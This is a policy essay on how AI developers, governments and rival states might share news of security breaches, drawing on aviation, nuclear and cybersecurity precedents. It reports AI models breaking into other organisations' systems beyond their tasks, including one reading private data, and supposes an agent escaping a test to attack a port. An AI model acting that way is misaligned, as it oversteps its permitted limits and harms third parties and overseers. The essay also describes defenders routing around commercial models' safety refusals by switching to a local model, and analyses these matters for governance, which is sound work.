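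*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers three scenarios for the US government, including one in which a foreign attacker steals a model's weights. It recommends a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, an emergency unit, regular interviews with developers' employees, and auditors who work inside the companies. The boldest proposal is the auditors, who are modelled on the inspectors the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. An auditor with access to security logs could learn of a breach even if executives preferred to hide it. But each auditor is also one more person who could leak the company's secrets or have their account stolen.

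They also warned that the government may be much less able to respond once weights have leaked, so a hotline helps most while a theft is in progress.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting schemes manage both to help everyone learn and to hold the guilty to account, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer the facts. They suggest separate channels for the two purposes.

American aviation already uses this separation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the reports the following year. It removes names before passing on the lessons, and the FAA generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations that they reported promptly. For AI, an agency with no power to fine anyone might receive breach reports, while a separate regulator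 investigates negligence using other evidence. Removing names would protect developers much less than it protects pilots, because a developer would be easier to identify than one of several hundred thousand pilots.

### Slow officials

How well a government relays breach reports depends on its staff, and CISA, which fills that role in the United States, lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, two NIST officials were still "sketching the problem space" in a presentation titled *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

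That breach was also a small test of reporting to government first, and doing so did not obviously help. There is no public sign that investigators connected the intrusion to OpenAI in the four days or more between Hugging Face's report and the companies' own discovery. Four days, though short for a police investigation, is a long time for a developer with an attacker in its network. News of the Medicare breach also spread slowly through the Australian government after OpenAI told a single agency.

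### Leaks from the government itself

A collection of breach reports would be an attractive target for hackers, since it would list which developers had weak defences and how intruders had got past them. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported in November that intruders had got into one of the US military's largest cloud systems. They counted at least six other recently disclosed federal incidents, including two at the FBI. The seriousness of the Air Force breach is in dispute, as an unnamed source cited in Business Standard's *Hackers breach US Air Force cloud system, but critical operations safe* (2026) said it was a minor nuisance that had touched no classified systems.

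Hackers can steal breach reports from the agency that receives them. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments that chemical plants were legally required to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files but told the companies to assume they might have. A developer can reduce this danger by reporting the intruder's method without including its own network plans, and the agency can delete the details once it has sent the warnings.

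### What the government wants for itself

The authority in this scheme has to be neutral, or at least look neutral to the companies that confide in it. The American task force would struggle to meet that test. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. In February 2026 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's lawyers would have reason to hesitate before sending these officials a candid account of a security failure.

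Governments may also prefer to keep what they learn to themselves. An intelligence agency that knows about an intruder may want to watch it for months, or to use the software flaw it exploited against someone else. Warning the other developers would end the operation.

The FBI made a choice of this kind in 2021, after a criminal gang locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. The FBI secretly obtained the key to unlock the files but held it back for almost three weeks, because it was planning an operation against the gang and did not want to alert its members. The gang went offline before the operation began. The FBI's director later said that the bureau had made the decision jointly with other agencies and that testing the key also took time. Even so, businesses spent those weeks rebuilding systems that they could have unlocked.

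A deadline would limit this kind of delay. The law could require the authority to warn other likely targets within a day or two unless a senior official signed a written reason for waiting, and require someone outside the agency to review those reasons later. None of the five sets of rules in the table has such a deadline. CIRCIA comes closest, with its duty to pass on anonymised indicators.

### Whether a duty to report makes companies share less

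The Frontier Model Forum fears that reporting duties would make its members say less to one another, which is plausible. An engineer who mentions a strange login to a rival may create evidence that the engineer's company knew of a breach by that date. The company's lawyers will then want to approve every message, so the rival will hear about the login a week late.

Wei and Heim's finding about fines supports this, but the effect depends a good deal on how the law treats the reports. CIRCIA was written to protect companies that report. Regulators generally cannot punish a company using information they obtained only through its report, nobody can sue a company merely for filing one, and filing does not waive legal privilege. CISA can also demand information from a company it suspects of hiding an incident, and can issue a subpoena if the company does not answer. A company therefore risks more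 by hiding a breach than by reporting it. The task force's October statement demands full disclosure and warns that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but it offers no such protection to companies that report.

Requiring developers to report every suspicious login would flood the agency and frighten engineers. If they had to report only when they had good reason to believe that someone had copied their model weights, the agency would receive very few reports, and each would deserve attention. California's reporting requirement is too narrow to cover such theft.

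A developer can also report to a government agency without waiting for its answer. It could send the intruder's address and method to the agency and to its closest rivals in the same hour, and leave the agency to warn everyone else. If the agency doesn't want the rivals told, because one of them is a suspect or an operation is under way, it can ask for a delay in advance or within a few hours. The developer would still depend on officials for what only they can do, such as checking classified intelligence or compelling another company to open its logs.

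## The case for telling everyone

If a breached company tells the public, nobody has to choose who gets a warning, as a sharing group or government agency would. Startups, foreign developers and companies on no contact list learn of the breach at the same time as the largest rivals, so no competitor gains from hearing early. Outsiders can also check what the company says about the breach.

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued for openness on the day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into his company. In a statement to CBS News and others, he said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He said it would be solved in the open, with AI available to every defender. Delangue was talking about AI safety in general, and his company has a commercial interest in this position because its business depends on openly shared models.

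Hugging Face's notice about its own breach is evidence for disclosing breaches publicly. It explained that the intruder had used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. Any company that processes strangers' files could check for similar weaknesses. The notice also said that when staff asked commercial frontier models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. They advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, advice that a small firm outside every sharing group could follow the same day.

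### The parallel with product recalls

Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Chris Parker, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, compares the Hugging Face breach with a product recall. A manufacturer may find a defect that neither its customers nor its regulator can see, so the rules have to encourage companies to disclose defects and punish those that don't. Parker's colleague Timothy Laseter worries more that companies may hide problems if reporting one automatically brings penalties or a shutdown.

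Car recalls are a better comparison for a breach at a shared supplier than for stolen weights, which a developer cannot recall. In November 2008, Honda recalled about 4,000 cars because airbag inflators made by its supplier Takata could explode. Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW also used Takata inflators but did not begin large American recalls until 2013. Takata had at first blamed a narrow manufacturing fault, so the other carmakers had little reason to think that Honda's public notice applied to them. If a public notice gives the wrong cause, other companies at risk can wrongly conclude that they are safe.

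### Google's announcement in 2010

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an intruder who had stolen some of its intellectual property. On 12 January 2010 it published *A new approach to China*, which traced the attack to China and disclosed that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. Google was still contacting those companies when it published. *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reports that Google had already begun warning activists whose email might be exposed.

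Google called this openness unusual and gave a partly political reason for it. It believed the attackers mainly wanted the email of Chinese human rights activists. In the same post, it announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results.

Most of the other victims said nothing. Adobe announced an attack the same day, and a few others, including the hosting company Rackspace, acknowledged one soon afterwards. In March, Google (2010) still referred only to "more than twenty other U.S. companies". The attack on Morgan Stanley became public in 2011, after hackers published the emails of a security firm that had worked for it.

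Google privately warned the victims it knew about. Its public announcement also reached companies it had not identified and put pressure on a competitor to repair its software. Two days later, the security firm McAfee reported that the attackers had exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft had known of the flaw since September and planned to fix it in February. After the German and French authorities advised people to use other browsers, Microsoft released an emergency fix on 21 January. Publicity probably brought the fix forward by several weeks, though some of the credit belongs to Google and others, who had also helped Microsoft privately.

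Publicity also had a drawback. Working attack code for the flaw was on the public internet by 15 January, six days before the fix, where criminals with no link to the original attackers could use it.

Google did not say exactly what it had lost. In April the New York Times, citing an unnamed person, reported that the intruders had taken source code for the system that controls passwords across Google's services. By then, competitors had been able to act on the warning for three months without knowing what was taken.

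### FireEye and SolarWinds

FireEye, an American company that sold security software and investigated breaches, disclosed on 8 December 2020 that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its staff used to test customers' defences (FireEye, 2020). It published hundreds of detection rules that let other companies' security software recognise the tools, and a list of software flaws that organisations should fix. The tools did not exploit any secret flaws, so publishing the rules gave attackers little help.

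FireEye's competitors NetWitness and SonicWall told their own readers about the rules, SonicWall in *Breach of FireEye Offensive Tools*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* linked to them. FireEye had also shared the rules with partners and government agencies, but sharing them only privately would have missed many organisations that the thief might attack, including customers of smaller rivals.

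FireEye did not explain in its first notice how the attacker had got in. Its investigators uncovered the SolarWinds campaign by tracing the intrusion to a tampered update of Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published a detailed account, with indicators of compromise, the next day.

As many as 18,000 organisations had installed the tampered update. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had then broken into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Microsoft, which competes with FireEye in security, found the tampered software in its own network. It also helped FireEye take control of an internet domain the attackers used to send commands.

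Private exchanges had failed to expose the same campaign. Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in May 2020. The department called in investigators from FireEye and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, later blocked an attack through Orion and treated it as an isolated incident. Each organization knew of one strange event and had no reason to suspect thousands more. Once FireEye published the indicators, every Orion customer could search its own logs for them.

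However, the attackers learned from FireEye's first notice, on 8 December, that FireEye had found them, while their other victims didn't know what to look for until the second notice five days later.

An AI developer whose model weights were stolen could copy only part of FireEye's response. FireEye could write rules to detect its stolen tools because they would run on victims' machines, but stolen weights would run on the thief's machines, where defenders cannot look. The developer could still describe the kinds of attack its model is good at, so that others could strengthen their defences against those attacks first.

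### What listed companies must publish

Google and FireEye chose to announce their breaches in detail, but companies listed in the United States now have less choice. The Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule already applied to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has applied to Anthropic since it listed in November 2026.

The SEC (2023) gives a company four business days to publicly report a material breach, starting when the company decides that the breach is material rather than when it discovers the breach. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably. A breach is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. If Anthropic discovered on a Monday that somebody had copied its weights and decided on Thursday that the theft was material, its report would be due the following Wednesday.

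The report must describe the breach's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. It can leave out technical details if publishing them would hinder the repair. The company must amend the report when missing facts emerge.

A theft of weights would almost certainly be material to Anthropic, whose models are its main product. Alphabet is so large that it could more easily conclude that the theft of a training method was not material. The rule covers a company's own systems and data, so it probably would not require a developer to report that its agent had broken into someone else's network.

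In its October IPO filing, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. One had gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic also warned that hackers or false job applicants might obtain information about its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported, but rivals cannot tell from such a general warning whether a breach has happened.

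#### The national-security delay

The attorney general can postpone a report for up to 30 days on grounds of national security or public safety, then for up to 30 more, and in extraordinary circumstances for up to another 60. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected officials to use this power only in exceptional cases. AT&T obtained two delays in 2024 after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, and it told the public almost three months after learning of the theft. A developer that had lost a model capable of serious cyberattacks would have at least as strong a case for delay.

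#### Whether the rule helps attackers

In *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2023) explained that she had voted against the rule because attackers can learn from a company's report when it noticed them, how much it knows and how much money is at stake, and can learn more from each amendment. A ransomware gang also tried to use the rule in November 2023, a month before the reporting duty took effect, by complaining to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack.

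In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow the reporting duty, according to freewritings.law. One of them, the community bankers' association ICBA (2026), argued that publishing operational details could help attackers plan. The duty still applied in September, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed dropping it by early December. The duty may still change, since A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a broad SEC effort to cut disclosure requirements.

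#### Warning a rival before telling investors

Under the SEC's breach disclosure rule, a company may privately warn others at risk from the same attacker as soon as it discovers a breach, even before deciding whether the breach is material. Gerding (2024), writing as a senior SEC official, clarified this in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* for companies that thought the rule barred them from privately sharing more than they had filed. His statement has no legal force, but it quotes the SEC's own explanation of the rule.

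A separate regulation limits when companies can give important unpublished news to shareholders and market professionals. Most competitors are neither, but Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic could still warn them privately if they expressly agreed to keep the information confidential.

### Whether notification laws reduce harm

Laws on consumer data offer some evidence that compulsory disclosure reduces harm. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when an intruder had taken their personal data, and most other states followed over the next few years. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared how identity-theft complaints to the FTC changed from 2002 to 2009 in states that had adopted a law and states that had not. This method removes the effects of lasting differences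 between states and of trends that affect every state alike. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

The result is modest and somewhat fragile. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The data could also understate the benefit, because people who receive a notice may check their accounts and complain about fraud they would otherwise have missed.

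Breach notices can reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive one can replace a card or freeze their credit before a thief uses their data, and companies that want to avoid sending them have a reason to improve their security. The second effect would probably carry over to AI developers, provided they expected to detect a theft and have to disclose it. The first carries over poorly because nobody can cancel stolen model weights.

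A developer also does not know whom a thief might later harm with its model. Banks, hospitals and smaller AI companies could be targets, and only a public notice would reach most of them. They could then repair known flaws and watch for more capable attacks, but the 6.1% figure does not measure how much this would help.

### Thin notices and free advertising

Public notices often lack the details that a competitor needs. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information about the Hugging Face breach, including how OpenAI's model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but set no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Companies have reasons to be vague in a public notice, because lawyers, investors and attackers read it. Those reasons would matter less in a message to a rival's security team.

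A developer can also use a notice to advertise. Announcing that a model broke into another company by itself is embarrassing, but it shows customers and investors what the model can do. Axios reported that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and argued that models with strong hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses first. The argument is reasonable, and advertising was hardly OpenAI's main motive, given how much it had to regret. But a company could similarly exaggerate the power of a stolen model, and outsiders would struggle to check the claim.

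A useful notice includes information its readers can act on. FireEye used its notice to promote its own products, but also to give everyone else the detection rules they needed to protect themselves.

### Staged disclosure

The usual compromise is to warn the organisations that can act, repair the damage, and then publish a full account. Google's Project Zero has long done this with software flaws. It tells the maker privately and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it publicly names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the details.

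The seven-day limit is the better model after a breach, because an attacker is already at work. The developer could warn its government and the most likely next targets on the first day, and within about a week publish a short notice describing what kind of breach occurred and what others should check. It could publish the technical account once the affected companies had made repairs. If the news leaked, or the attacker moved on to companies the developer had not warned, the developer should publish the notice immediately.

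OpenAI and Hugging Face ended up with something similar in July 2026, although the public notice came before the useful private exchange. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also contributed to the long report that Hugging Face published later that month. Working together on such a report lets each company correct the other's mistakes.

The SEC's rule permits this sequence. It allows immediate private warnings, then requires a short public report and later amendments. A company can also publish before deciding whether a breach is material. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) encourages companies to file such early notices under a different heading, so that investors don't mistake them for reports of material breaches.

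Companies outside the first group remain exposed during the private stage, so the developer has to keep to the end date it set at the start. It could give an information-sharing centre a copy of the short notice in advance, with permission to publish it if the developer misses the date.

After model weights are stolen, a developer that has closed the intruder's route has little reason to delay telling the public, unless investigators have a real chance of seizing the stolen copy before it spreads.

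## The case for warning a rival state

A rival government may need to hear about a breach directly and before any public notice, because it could mistake the effects for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American developer's test and breaks into the control systems of a Chinese port. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and would have to guess whether the US government had ordered it. They could learn from a call within the hour that nobody had ordered it, and which of the agent's accounts to block.

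Some breaches also endanger both countries. If criminals copy a model that is good at hacking, they can use it against Chinese banks as easily as American ones. The Chinese government could warn its banks only if it knew about the theft. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted both arguments about nuclear dangers during the Cold War.

### What nuclear rivals agreed to tell each other

The table sets out the agreements that bear most closely on breaches.

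| Agreement | What triggers a warning | Who receives it | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems. Each counts only if it could create a risk of nuclear war | The other superpower | Notify it immediately |
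| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, 1980 | Theft of nuclear material, or a credible threat of theft | States that seem to the victim to be concerned and, where appropriate, international organisations | Take appropriate steps to inform them as soon as possible |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety | States that are or may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Notify them at once, then promptly supply information that helps to limit the harm |
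| US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987, extended to cyber incidents in 2013 | Missile launches and other events listed in arms-control agreements; since 2013, cyber incidents of national concern | The other country's centre | Send the notices that the agreements require; cyber messages are voluntary |

A missile fired by mistake, or by an officer acting without orders, could look like the start of a war. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement therefore requires a state that has lost control of one of its nuclear weapons to warn the other side, even though the admission is embarrassing. The state must also try to destroy the weapon or make it harmless.

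The clause on missile-warning systems covers a situation closer to a computer breach. If someone interferes with one side's system, that side must tell the other, even though this reveals that the system is vulnerable and perhaps temporarily blind. Without this message, a side that lost its radar might assume its rival was jamming it before an attack. When the situation is less clear, the agreement lets each side volunteer information or ask for it.

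#### Chernobyl

No treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the staff at first looked for a leak at their own plant. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats they knew of no accident. The Soviet news agency confirmed one that evening in a few sentences, nearly three days after the explosion. By then, other governments had lost time they could have used to keep cattle indoors and warn parents about fresh milk, which can carry radioactive iodine to children.

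States negotiated the Early Notification Convention within five months of the Chernobyl accident. It requires a state to report an accident's time, place and nature first, and to add the probable cause, the weather and the expected spread of radiation as they become known. A state therefore cannot wait to report an accident until it fully understands what happened. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI's Jason Kwon admitted that waiting for a full understanding had been a mistake.

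The convention does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but they may do so, and all five recognised nuclear powers said they would. On 3 October 1986, a week after the convention opened for signature, an explosion near Bermuda crippled the K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Reagan within about a day, before the submarine sank. Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Iceland the following week, so he had his own reason to prevent a misunderstanding.

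Soviet secrecy about Chernobyl failed because Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Stolen model weights emit nothing that a neighbouring country could measure, so a government that keeps quiet about the theft has less reason to fear exposure.

#### Stolen nuclear material

The closest parallel to stolen model weights is stolen uranium or plutonium. China, Russia and the United States have all joined the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which requires a victim of such a theft to tell other states. The victim needs their help because their police and border guards may be able to intercept the material.

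The convention lets the victim decide which states seem to be concerned. The victim does not have to reveal anything that would endanger its own security or the protection of its material, and recipients must keep confidential whatever it tells them in confidence. The duty covers only material for peaceful use, so a state that lost plutonium from a weapons factory would not have to warn anyone.

A similar rule for AI would let Washington tell Beijing that somebody had copied a model with dangerous hacking skills, without naming the developer or describing its defences. The warning would be less useful than one about plutonium, because seizing one copy of the weights would not show that the thief had no others. Other countries could still use the warning to prepare for attacks.

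### A line that somebody answers

A duty to notify achieves little unless the right person reads the message. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, and their staff work around the clock. Most of their messages are routine notices in a fixed format. Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. This traffic tests the equipment and keeps the translators in practice, so an urgent message goes to people who already know the system. The exchange was still vulnerable to politics, and Russia stopped sending most of the notices after it suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

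A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the news never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. When the rocket went up on 25 January 1995, they took it for a possible American missile. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The alarm ended within minutes, once the rocket was clearly not heading for Russia. A warning about an AI security breach could fail in the same way if it reached a foreign ministry but not the country's network defenders.

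In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed that each side could use the centres to ask the other about a worrying cyber incident. They also told their national computer emergency teams to exchange indicators of malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory. This is probably the nearest precedent for rival states sharing the technical traces of a breach, but it had little time to work, because the two countries cut back their cooperation after Russia seized Crimea the following year. In the best-known cyber message sent through the centres, on 31 October 2016, the United States warned Russia against interfering in its presidential election. The link worked, but the message was an accusation, so it is little evidence of whether either side would use the link to admit a failure.

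### Sharing the remedy

A warning helps more if the recipient has a way to protect itself. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authority. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have similar locks, since a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have destroyed an American city. They spoke publicly about the idea, and American scientists discussed it with Soviet colleagues, but the United States did not hand over its designs.

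Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the outcome depends on the technology as well as politics. If a device is simple, its owner can explain the principle to a rival, whose engineers can then build their own version. Complex devices require long contact between specialists, who pass on practical knowledge that no document contains. That contact can also reveal how the owner's weapons work. In the 1990s, Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in American locks, but the United States decided not to share them.

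The same distinction would apply after an AI breach. An American official could explain in one call how an agent escaped a test environment, and a Chinese developer could check its own tests the same day. But teaching that developer to protect its weights from state hackers would take months and reveal a lot about American defences.

American developers have so far kept some of their best defensive tools from China. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that this group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese defenders therefore knew about the danger but could not use the model to look for flaws in their own software.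 They do benefit when a foreign supplier repairs a product they use.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China already have hotlines, but these have failed in several crises. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh give four examples in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Nobody answered American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. China left a separate line between the two defence ministries unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

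The Belgrade case is the most worrying precedent for using a hotline to explain an AI accident. The United States said it had bombed the Chinese embassy by mistake, which is the kind of message a hotline is meant to carry. President Clinton could not speak to President Jiang Zemin until a week after the bombing, and by then crowds had attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. Many people in China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

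Politics caused these failures more than equipment did. China's leaders seem to have wanted to show their anger, or to settle their position before anyone spoke for the country. Some Chinese officials have also compared hotlines to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver, because they believe the lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China. Procedure can also delay a warning. Elmgren and Koh note that a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice, by which time a runaway agent could have done most of its damage.

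An earlier agreement about hacking had mixed results. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain, and that each would respond promptly when the other asked for help against malicious online activity. They also planned a hotline for requests that stalled. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American businesses for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

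### Voluntary rules at the United Nations

UN members have no general duty to report breaches to one another. The closest equivalent is a set of eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, which experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed in 2015. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, should help another state that asks for assistance when its critical infrastructure is attacked, and should encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws.

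In 2021 a later group of experts said that a state that suffers an attack should notify the state from whose territory it seems to come. The recipient should acknowledge the notice, but doing so does not mean accepting the claims in it. An attack from a country's territory also does not by itself make that country's government responsible. This approach would suit a case like the escaped agent in the Chinese port, because Washington could help stop the agent without first accepting blame.

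The UN opened a global directory of contact points in May 2024. Each participating state can list a diplomat and a technical specialist, and the UN regularly tests whether they respond. More than 100 states have joined. Officials can use the directory to find whom to call at any hour, but it doesn't specify which breaches justify a call.

The norms mostly concern victims who ask for help, so they don't work well for stolen model weights. If criminals steal a model from an American developer, their next victims may be Chinese banks, which won't know to ask for help.

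### The US–China channel

In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would work on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September he met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a way to share information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). The Chinese state news agency gave few details of the AI discussion.

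Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and, separately, "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no opening date and left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

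Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the channel was working.

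Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to AI technology. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

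By 5 December neither government had announced whether the channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. That day Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China. Wickham, in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*, quotes her as saying that the two sides "need not agree on everything" to set these up. The proposal is notable for coming from a spy chief, since intelligence services often have the strongest reasons to keep a breach secret.

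### Designs for the channel

Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published the most detailed public design after the Beijing summit. They propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that carries only technical facts about urgent incidents. It would create no enforceable commitments, and officials would not use it to argue about export controls or AI policy. Staff would also exchange routine messages between emergencies, as the nuclear centres do.

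They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, is compromised, or is misused in a way that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable, would not count. Their examples include an AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries, and model weights that spread uncontrollably after non-state actors steal them.

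The channel would cover theft by third parties but not attacks that a government had clearly attributed to a state. If a criminal gang stole an American model and began selling copies, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing. If American investigators concluded that Chinese state hackers had stolen it, Washington would complain elsewhere. This would keep the most bitter arguments out of the channel, but officials would face a difficult choice in the first days after a theft, when they may not know who the thief is.

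Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of the channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier developers. The State Department already hosts the American nuclear centre. The Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military links first.

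A later report, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a larger standing body. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials and company representatives, and would cover both military and civilian matters. The reviews are a useful addition because they would let each side ask why a warning came late without arguing about it during an emergency.

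The body is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. The agreement has survived several crises, but China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A gap that long would matter more in talks about AI incidents than in yearly talks about maritime safety.

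MacCarthy and Schonander would start smaller, with regular meetings where technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, perhaps with a promise to call between meetings if something extraordinary happens. They think trying to agree on red lines for matters such as model theft would be too ambitious for the next round of talks. They also warn that it matters who attends. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

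Their approach would probably be easier to sustain, but no one would learn from an exchange of testing methods that a model had been stolen. The promise to call between meetings is what matters for a breach, and it would need named contacts on both sides.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a wider group of governments and companies endorsed sharing news of incidents. The French presidency published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and AI control incidents, "whether it's between companies and government, between governments or between AI companies". They also want to share other important early signs of serious harm.

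The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists all the signatories. They include the leaders of nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies, but the Dutch list is probably more reliable because it gives every name.

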